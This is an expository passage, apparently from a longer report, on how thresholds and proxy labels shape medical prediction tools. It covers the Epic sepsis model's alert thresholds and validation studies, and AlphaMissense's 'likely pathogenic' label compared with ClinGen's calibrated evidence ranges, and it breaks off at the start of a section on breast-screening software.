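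Developers who can't replace a proxy can still limit the harm by choosing the model's inputs carefully. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, argue that adding more data doesn't always help. If two patients have the same diagnoses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but may just have better access to care. If so, including past spending improves the prediction of cost but worsens the prediction of need.

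They proved a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model, and Z an input the developer might add. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller average squared error in predicting Y. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

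Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic patient data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real records to protect confidentiality. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The larger model included race, which the commercial product did not, so the test doesn't show how much dropping past costs alone would have improved that product.

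A developer who has no data on Y can't check directly whether an input meets the condition, and has to rely on assumptions about how the proxy arose. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, even one too small to train a model on, and using those data to choose the inputs. Comparing possible labels may not take much data either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes AEquity, a method its developers used to compare the same three labels on 1,024 records, or 3% of the data they had.

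## The alert threshold of a hospital sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but no single test detects sepsis, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common among hospital patients. A model can predict sepsis only after someone has defined it.

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to a large part of the US hospital market. Its customers can use the Epic Sepsis Model to watch for sepsis automatically. Epic released the model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. By Epic's own count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

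### From the patient's record to a pop-up

Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other entries in the patient's record. The original model is a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs using the same fixed weights at every hospital. The new model combines many small decision trees. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables, and that a hospital can have it adjusted to its own patients. The scores rank patients by risk but are not probabilities.

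Epic suggests a threshold, and each hospital decides whether to use it. For the original model, Epic recommended a score of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two county emergency departments in Houston that used this threshold. An alert interrupted clinicians when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. A hospital that Aquino described in the magazine CAP Today used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. For the new version, Epic recommends starting an evaluation at 25 and leaves the final value to the hospital.

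Staff responses to an alert also vary. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that in two children's emergency departments using another vendor-developed sepsis model, the alert went to a nurse and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team meeting about the patient.

Someone at the hospital has to set the threshold, so it is less hidden than the rule in New York's DNA software. But a nurse who sees a pop-up learns only that the patient's score has passed the threshold. To judge how seriously to take the alert, she also needs to know how often such alerts are right, which depends on what the hospital counts as sepsis.

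### What counts as sepsis

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the original model on the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing, and dated the onset of sepsis by when clinicians acted on it. Like the diagnosis codes in the kidney example, these billing codes leave out patients whose illness no doctor recognised.

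Researchers usually identify sepsis by applying clinical criteria to patients' records. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, a patient must have both a suspected infection and failing organs. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first close to the time of the culture. They counted organs as failing if the patient's score rose by two points on the SOFA scale, which scores organ failure from measurements such as creatinine. US hospitals report the quality of their care under a different definition, SEP-1, which is based on signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed another, the Adult Sepsis Event, which tracks sepsis across the population and requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

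Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one set of scores against all three definitions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, ran the new model on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. The table reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns assume a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

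| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. But its alerts were right less often under SEP-1, mainly because that definition counts fewer than half as many cases. A vendor advertising the model's AUROC of 0.94 and a critic reporting that 94% of its alerts were wrong would both be accurate.

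The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from one with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

A sepsis label based on clinical criteria also depends on doctors' judgement. A patient who never received a culture and antibiotics can't meet Sepsis-3, however ill they were. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore contains no untreated cases, which are the ones an early warning system most needs to find.

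### The 2021 test at the University of Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known external validation of the original model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. Their definition of sepsis combined criteria from public health surveillance with criteria for assessing the quality of care (Dai and Pratte, 2021, *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*).

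At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model's sensitivity was 33% and its false positive rate was about 17%, so patients with sepsis were only about twice as likely to be flagged as those without. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The journal first printed this number as 15 and corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). Readers could have spotted the error, because a positive predictive value of 12% implies about eight.

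Staff would need eight evaluations to find one case if they assessed each flagged patient only once. If they reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct flags. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have sped up sepsis treatment for about one in 38 of all flagged patients.

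The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had given customers figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that he considered billing codes alone an imprecise definition of sepsis. Hospitals could not easily have discovered the difference. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) pointed out that Epic had published no validation of its own. The Michigan researchers, quoted by Patient Safety Solutions, described "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

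*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, with a low threshold and without the tuning that a hospital should do first. But the threshold they tested, 6, was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it missed at 6, and the AUROC would have been the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

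Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because the original model's performance varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Compared with simple bedside scoring rules, the model was more accurate at its highest thresholds but missed more cases and gave later warnings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (2023).

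### Predictions made after doctors had acted

The original model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics can therefore raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about something she already suspects. A test that includes these late predictions credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis.

Another Michigan team measured how the model's accuracy changed with the timing of the predictions they included. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes their data, which covered 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when they kept only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after treatment had begun, it was 0.47, slightly worse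 than chance, according to Dutta and colleagues.

The Houston study found a similar problem with timing. The median warning time was zero, so at least half the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis. The model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window.

These results don't apply to the new version. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis with the onset moved back to when a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis). The AUROCs at their four health systems fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

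Dutta and colleagues found no drop in the AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they discarded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. Discarding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but a summary of the positive predictive value across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the filter also changed the mix of patients, which makes the fall in the AUROC hard to interpret. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the new model doesn't lose significant accuracy before doctors recognise sepsis, and the evidence from the other four health systems supports this conclusion.

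### One score at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters and silently ran the original model on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing the models on the same patients is fairer than comparing the new results with the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 study covered only hospitalised patients and the new study included many short emergency visits.

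Each health system had adjusted the new model to its own patients. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of cases at each site.

| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 15.4% |
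| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 37 | 6% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 4% | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's starting threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. A hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold, or kept the vendor's suggestion, would not know which trade-off it had made until it tested the model on its own patients.

The last column reflects a less visible rule. Epic advises against using any score from the first hour unless the patient already has a blood count, because those early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all cases, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. At Emory, it falls only to 54%. The rule's effect depends largely on how quickly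 a hospital draws and tests blood, which is unrelated to the model.

Epic's own figures were much closer to the outside results this time. Two Epic employees told the researchers in a video call that the new version had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The outside results were close to that range at Michigan and Oregon and above it at the other two sites. Dutta and colleagues also found a positive predictive value of 20% at 60% sensitivity, compared with Epic's 14% to 20%. Outside testing also showed differences between sites that a hospital could not have worked out from the vendor's averages. Such testing is now fairly common. By August 2025, researchers had produced 22 studies of this model and two other Epic tools, covering 34 sites, according to TechTarget.

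### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle and colleagues showed how much the unit of counting matters. They tested the version without local adjustment, at a threshold of 25, on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each correct alarm.

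They then judged the predictions hour by hour. Starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each correct alarm.

The first set of figures may reasonably matter more to a team that adds high-risk patients to a watchlist once, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer every pop-up. Other teams' per-prediction results were better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four hours in Wong and colleagues' study, where the sites had adjusted the model locally. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged their results over each hour of the stay, which gave the model little credit for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

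Hospitals often respond to frequent alerts by muting them for a while. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis suppresses a later, well-timed alert. The drop in AUROC may overstate the harm, since staff have already been warned once about that patient. But the length of the silence can matter as much as the threshold, so a hospital should test both together.

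### Older thresholds in the training data

Doctors used thresholds long before they used software. A guideline may recommend treatment when a blood value passes a round number, so patients just above that number get more treatment than patients just below it. Developers later train models on records that show how patients fared after this treatment.

Suppose 10% of patients just below a threshold die, and 12% of those just above it would die without treatment. If doctors treat only the second group and the treatment halves the risk, 6% of them die. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk of death for the sicker patients. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to treat would shift treatment away from the group in which it had prevented deaths.

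Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each variable, so a person can inspect each curve. They then searched the curves for sudden jumps and for places where the risk falls as the illness gets worse.

In three sets of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, spanning about three decades, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range but began to fall at 150 units. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. Treatment with water and electrolytes also increased at about 150. In the newest records, the risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and lower above 5, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Sudden rises in risk at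 ages 50, 55 and 60 in the older records had become smoother, but one at 80 remained.

Treatment is a plausible cause of these patterns, but the records can't prove it. Many patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney disease for years and come to intensive care for some less dangerous reason. Lengerich and colleagues accept that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause, and that some jumps may come from too few patients at extreme values.

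They did not test Epic's model, which predicts sepsis rather than death. But the new version learns from past patients' laboratory values, and its target label also contains round numbers. The SOFA scale gives points for organ failure in steps, one of them at a creatinine of 3.5. One patient may gain the point that makes the case sepsis while another with almost identical results does not. Adjusting the model to local data would not fix this, because the local records use the same scale.

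### Whether the alerts help patients

An accurate sepsis model can still fail to help patients if staff ignore its alerts or were about to treat the patient anyway. Researchers can avoid influencing care by running the model silently, as the Boston studies did, but then nobody acts on the alerts. When alerts are live, a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders can help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues thought this problem was limited in their study because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version went live, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one.

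Epic answered its critics in 2021 partly by citing a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of the model in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is paying more attention to sepsis may record milder cases as sepsis.

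In an invented example, a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis and 15 deaths before it introduces alerts. Afterwards, doctors also diagnose 50 mild cases that they would once have called simple infections, and one of these patients dies. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 15% to 10.7%, although the alerts have prevented no deaths. To rule out this effect, a hospital would have to choose at random which patients' alerts reach the staff, and count deaths among all the patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

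## What "likely pathogenic" means in a genetic variant classifier

Each hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model has to find out for itself what a score of 25 means for its patients. Genetics laboratories have a similar problem with software that predicts whether a change in a person's DNA causes disease, but a professional body has tested several of these tools and published how much each range of scores should count as evidence. One of the tested tools is AlphaMissense, from the AI company Google DeepMind. Its developers applied the label "likely pathogenic" to about a third of all the changes it scored, although geneticists already used that phrase for something much closer to a diagnosis.

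### Three labels for 71 million variants

A missense variant is a change to one letter of DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Most are benign (harmless), but others are pathogenic, meaning they cause disease, such as cystic fibrosis or sickle-cell anaemia. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), an average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, and experts had classified only about 0.1% of the 71 million possible ones.

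AlphaMissense gives each of the 71 million variants a score from 0 to 1. Its developers started from AlphaFold, their model for predicting protein structures, and trained it to distinguish variants that are common in humans and related primates from variants that nobody has seen. This label is an imperfect proxy for harm, because variants that badly damage health seldom become common, but many unseen variants are harmless.

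The developers then rescaled the scores using ClinVar, a public archive in which laboratories and expert panels record whether variants cause disease. *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, part of an online course by the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, gives the thresholds. Scores up to 0.34 are "likely benign", scores from 0.34 to 0.564 are "uncertain", and higher scores are "likely pathogenic". The developers chose these values so that 90% of the variants given either "likely" label would be correctly labelled (for "likely pathogenic", a positive predictive value of 90%). The classifier labelled 57% of all possible missense variants likely benign, 32% likely pathogenic and 11% uncertain.

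All of this was public. Google DeepMind released the scores, told users that they could choose their own threshold, and wrote that the predictions were "not designed to be used in the clinic directly". The labels were still an implicit choice for a clinic, because nobody responsible for diagnoses had approved the thresholds or the category names.

### The same words for a conclusion

Clinical laboratories classify variants as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign, following guidelines published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. A geneticist collects several kinds of evidence, such as whether the variant occurs in the sick members of a family and not the healthy ones, how common it is in the population, what it does to the protein in a laboratory experiment, and what software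 predicts. The guidelines grade each piece of evidence from "supporting" to "very strong" and give rules for combining them.

In a mathematical version of these rules, "likely pathogenic" means a probability of at least 90%, and "pathogenic" at least 99%, after all the evidence is combined. According to *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, laboratories treat both pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants as diagnostic. Doctors cannot base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance.

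AlphaMissense's label summarises only one of the items that go into such a conclusion, so the same variant often has different labels under the two systems. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examined 2,944 variants that were of uncertain significance under the guidelines although they already had some computational evidence. AlphaMissense predicted that 1,763 of them (60%) were pathogenic. Both labels can be right, since the software may predict that a variant is damaging when nobody has the family or laboratory evidence to confirm it. But a doctor who reads "likely pathogenic" in a report needs to know which system the label comes from.

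People can also drop the word "likely" when they copy the phrase. *Association of genetic variants, protein domains, and phenotypes*, a clinical study of a neurodevelopmental disorder, reported AlphaMissense scores above 0.564 as "pathogenic", the most certain of the five clinical classes.

### How ClinGen measured the strength of a score

ClinGen, a consortium funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health, sets standards for interpreting genes and variants. The 2015 guidelines allowed software predictions to count only as supporting evidence, and only if several tools agreed. The guidelines gave no thresholds, so laboratories often used those the tools' developers recommended.

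A ClinGen working group set out to replace this practice with measured values. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, tested 13 tools in the following way:

1. They took 11,834 rare missense variants that ClinVar classified as pathogenic, benign or likely to be one or the other in 2019. They had already removed the variants that developers were known to have used to train the tools.
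2. For each score a tool gave, they estimated the likelihood ratio, pathogenic against benign, from the variants with similar scores.
3. They repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a cautious value from the results.
4. For each strength of evidence, they found the score beyond which this cautious value always met the required likelihood ratio.

The required ratios depend on how common pathogenic variants are to begin with. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, using a database of variants from the general population. The points version of the guidelines gives supporting evidence 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, with negative points for evidence that a variant is benign. The likelihood ratio for n points is

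LR = 1,124^(n/8)

so one point requires a ratio of 2.4, two points 5.8 and four points 33.5. The researchers chose 1,124 so that the combinations of evidence in the guidelines would generally reach the intended probabilities. Starting from 4.41%, it takes six points to reach 90%.

Several widely used thresholds failed this test. At the threshold recommended by PolyPhen-2's developers, the likelihood ratio was 1.99, too low even for supporting evidence. At the recommended threshold for another tool, CADD, it was 0.157, so a score that laboratories had been counting towards a pathogenic classification was evidence that the variant was harmless. CADD's threshold also flagged 65% of the variants in the population database, about 15 times the estimated share that are pathogenic.

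Pejaver and colleagues recommended that a laboratory choose one tool before seeing any results and apply the new thresholds to it. This prevents an analyst from trying several tools and reporting the strongest result. Critics of repeated DNA calculations had used the Texas sharpshooter to describe the same problem. With these restrictions in place, ClinGen let the best tools count as strong evidence. Some geneticists worried that this would produce too many alarming results. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant per person with strong computational evidence of harm, and no more than four in any person.

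### The approved ranges for AlphaMissense

The working group later applied the same data and method to newer tools. The table compares the AlphaMissense ranges published in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) with the developers' labels. The likelihood ratios come from the formula.

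| Score | Developers' label | ClinGen evidence | Points | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 or more | Likely pathogenic | Strong, pathogenic | +4 | At least 33.5 |
| 0.972–0.989 | Likely pathogenic | Between moderate and strong | +3 | At least 13.9 |
| 0.906–0.971 | Likely pathogenic | Moderate | +2 | At least 5.8 |
| 0.792–0.905 | Likely pathogenic | Supporting | +1 | At least 2.4 |
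| 0.564–0.791 | Likely pathogenic | None | 0 | – |
| 0.340–0.563 | Uncertain | None | 0 | – |
| 0.170–0.339 | Likely benign | None | 0 | – |
| 0.100–0.169 | Likely benign | Supporting, benign | −1 | At most 0.42 |
| 0.071–0.099 | Likely benign | Moderate, benign | −2 | At most 0.17 |
| 0.070 or less | Likely benign | Between moderate and strong | −3 | At most 0.07 |

Even the highest AlphaMissense scores receive only four of the six points needed to classify a variant as "likely pathogenic" in the clinical sense, so the software can never support that classification without other evidence. Four points alone correspond to a 61% probability that the variant is pathogenic. About half the range of scores that the developers labelled "likely pathogenic" is worth no points.

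Suppose a laboratory finds a variant with a score of 0.70 in a child with epilepsy. Other evidence, from the family and a laboratory experiment, adds up to five points, which by ClinGen's values gives a 79% probability that the variant is pathogenic. A score of 0.70 adds no points under ClinGen's ranges, so the variant remains of uncertain significance and the family has no diagnosis. If the geneticist instead counted the classifier's label of "likely pathogenic" as supporting evidence, the total would rise to six points and the probability to 90%. She would then report the variant as likely pathogenic and probably stop looking for another cause.

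### Why 90% correct was not enough

The developers' 90% and ClinGen's zero points measure different things. The 90% is an average over every variant above 0.564, and the many variants scoring close to 1 raise it. A variant at 0.57 gets the same label as one at 0.99, though the evidence that it is pathogenic is much weaker. ClinGen had considered and rejected thresholds based on such averages because they would overstate the evidence for variants near the edge of a range.

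The mix of variants in ClinVar also matters. Laboratories submit variants they had some reason to investigate, so a higher proportion of variants are pathogenic in ClinVar than in people's genomes. EMBL-EBI's course explains that a score of 0.8 means about 8 in 10 such variants are likely to be pathogenic. If half the variants used for the rescaling were pathogenic, odds of 8 to 2 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise ClinGen's starting probability of 4.41% to only 16%. On the same assumption, a score of 0.70 has a ratio of 2.3, just under the 2.4 required for one point, and a score of 0.564 has a ratio of 1.3, which is almost no evidence. ClinGen's actual threshold for one point is 0.792, higher than this calculation suggests, partly because of its margin for error.

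The 4.41% starting probability is a choice. An earlier version of the framework assumed 10%, based on experience with patients referred for testing, and some developers still use that figure. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, which introduced a newer predictor, calibrated its scores with a starting probability of 10% and a constant of 350 instead of 1,124. By the same formula, strong evidence then requires a likelihood ratio of 18.7. A score with a ratio of 25 would count as strong on that scale but would earn three points on ClinGen's. Either starting point can be defended, but a laboratory should not assume "strong" means the same on both scales.

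### Whether the reference variants were independent

Calibration can make a tool look better than it is if it includes variants the tool was trained on. Pejaver and colleagues therefore removed those variants, including any used to train other tools whose scores a predictor took as inputs. For AlphaMissense, Bergquist and colleagues removed no further variants, because its developers had not trained it on ClinVar's classifications. The developers had used ClinVar to rescale the scores, but this probably did little harm, because rescaling changes the spacing between scores without changing the order of the variants, and ClinGen measured the evidence at each point on the scale anew.

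Geneticists often use software predictions when they classify a variant and submit it to ClinVar, so a predictor that agrees with ClinVar may be agreeing partly with older predictors. AlphaMissense can't have influenced the 2019 classifications directly, since it came out in 2023, but it draws on some of the same information as earlier tools, such as how a protein differs between species.

*Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a preprint by Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), tests this using classifications from ClinGen's expert panels, which record each item of evidence they use. The researchers removed the computational evidence, identified the variants that could still be classified, and compared those classifications with the predictions. With thresholds set separately for each gene, evidence from the tool REVEL pointed toward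 the same classification for 83% to 100% of variants, depending on the gene. This is reassuring, although it covers only 16 well-studied genes.

### Genes that the general thresholds do not fit

ClinGen pooled variants from 1,914 genes to get enough data. The main weakness of the resulting thresholds is that a score that is good evidence on average can be poor evidence in a particular gene. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) examined two other tools, REVEL and BayesDel, in each of 3,668 disease genes. Only about 10% of the score ranges contained enough known variants to check. In about 70% of those, the tool made more wrong predictions than ClinGen's general thresholds implied.

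AlphaMissense has similar problems. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compared its labels for 37 variants of the human gene IRF6 with experiments that tested whether each variant could repair a defect in zebrafish. AlphaMissense labelled 34 variants pathogenic, including 15 of the 18 that worked normally. If the other 19 were all harmful, the label's likelihood ratio in this gene was only 1.2.

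AlphaMissense scores are informative for BRCA1, a gene in which some variants greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, but at different thresholds. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* proposed counting scores of 0.65 or less as evidence that a variant is benign, and scores of 0.75 or more as evidence that it is pathogenic. Only 5% of the variants fell between the two. A BRCA1 variant with a score of 0.60 would then be "likely pathogenic" according to the developers, but its score would count as no evidence under ClinGen's general ranges and as evidence that it is benign under the BRCA1 thresholds. The likelihood ratio for the benign range was 0.13, but this is an average, and the evidence at 0.60 is probably weaker.

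Chen and colleagues tried to set such thresholds systematically. They estimated the share of variants that are pathogenic in each of 648 genes, which ranged from almost 0 to 32%, with a median of 5%. They then calibrated at least one of three tools separately for 132 genes. These are only 3% of disease genes, but laboratories test them often. They have a median of 565 uncertain missense variants, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

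The improvement was large for some genes. In MSH2, where some variants increase the risk of cancer, REVEL's evidence was in the correct direction for 93% of known variants with the gene's own thresholds, compared with 53% with the general ones. The benefit is less clear for AlphaMissense. The gene's own thresholds matched the required likelihood ratios better than the general ones in 47 of 98 genes, equally well in 17 and worse in 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

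For 2,637 other genes with too few known variants, the researchers pooled protein domains, which are sections of a protein with a recognisable structure. They grouped domains from different genes if a tool's scores were distributed similarly across them. With REVEL, more of the benign variants received evidence of being benign, but the share of pathogenic variants that received evidence of harm fell by 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report that when they used a gene's own thresholds where possible and the domain groups elsewhere, AlphaMissense's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.78, while that of another tool, MutPred2, fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

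ClinGen had already endorsed thresholds for individual genes where the data support them, but these thresholds make the system harder to inspect. A geneticist can keep the ten rows of the table above next to her screen. Under the new scheme, however, the same score can correspond to different strengths of evidence in two parts of one protein, so she will have to look up the calibrations, all of which Chen and colleagues have put on a public website.

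### Newer predictors and the same problem

Developers have produced more than 400 tools that predict the effects of variants, and ClinGen's two papers provide usable ranges for 16. AlphaMissense's default threshold failed, and so did the default for ESM1b, a model that learned patterns in protein sequences much as a language model does in text. Bergquist and colleagues also tried to calibrate EVE, but it had no scores for about half of the benign variants, so they recommended no thresholds for it.

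They also found that the new tools were at best modestly better than the four ClinGen had already recommended, although AlphaMissense's developers had reported that it outperformed other methods. A good benchmark result doesn't establish how much weight a given score deserves in the clinic. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) gives one reason for caution about the latest large models, including those that cover DNA outside genes. Pathogenic variants are much more common in some parts of the genome than in others, so a model can get a high score on a mixed benchmark partly by recognising which part a variant comes from. That doesn't help a geneticist choose between two variants in the same part.

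### What made the review possible

ClinGen carried out what can be called a parameter review, in which an accountable body decides the value of a threshold and records the decision, its reasons and its tested effects. It did not need the company's permission or code, because anyone can download AlphaMissense's scores for every possible variant. Defence experts, by contrast, spent years trying to get the code of New York's DNA software. ClinVar supplied thousands of variants whose effects were already known, whereas UK police have no such record of outcomes for their face searches. Laboratories had reason to follow the result because ClinGen refines the guidelines they already use.

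Two of the reviewers disclosed that they had helped develop some of the tools they assessed. The reviewers published their data and code, so a sceptical laboratory can repeat the calculations.

AlphaMissense came out in September 2023. The working group submitted its paper a year later, and the journal published it online in March 2025, almost 18 months after the tool's release. This would have taken longer without the earlier review, which had produced the method and the reference variants. Laboratories used the default thresholds of two older tools, PolyPhen-2 (2010) and CADD (2014), in patients' cases until ClinGen tested them in 2022.

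The review did not change the labels. ClinGen can tell laboratories how to count a score, but it does not control how a developer names a range of scores or how a public database displays it. The neurodevelopmental study that reported scores above 0.564 as "pathogenic" appeared in June 2025, three months after ClinGen's ranges for AlphaMissense. The study's scores came from a public heat map.

Laboratories could prevent some of this confusion by reporting the score and the points without the developers' label. Pejaver and colleagues similarly asked for each ClinVar entry to record the raw score and the exact version of the tool. Geneticists could then find and reconsider old classifications that relied on a prediction that no longer counts as evidence.

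## Setting the threshold of breast-screening software at each site

AlphaMissense gives a genetic variant the same score in every laboratory, so one professional body could publish score ranges for all laboratories. But breast-screening software scores X-ray images, which differ from one machine to the next. In one Swiss screening programme, the same threshold flagged one woman in 20 on one machine and almost one in four on another.

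The UK's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 71 to breast screening every three years. Two specialists, called readers, look at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. Services recall about 4% of women, and about four in five of those recalled do not have cancer. Some women who are not recalled are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening appointment. Doctors use these cases, called interval cancers, to judge how much screening misses.

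### What a score can trigger

Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, uses four images to compute a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches the threshold. A Birmingham service ran Mia in silent mode alongside its readers for eight months. According to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Mia's output was a recommendation to recall or not, with the suspicious areas marked. A reader would see the recommendation without its score, like the doctor in the kidney example.

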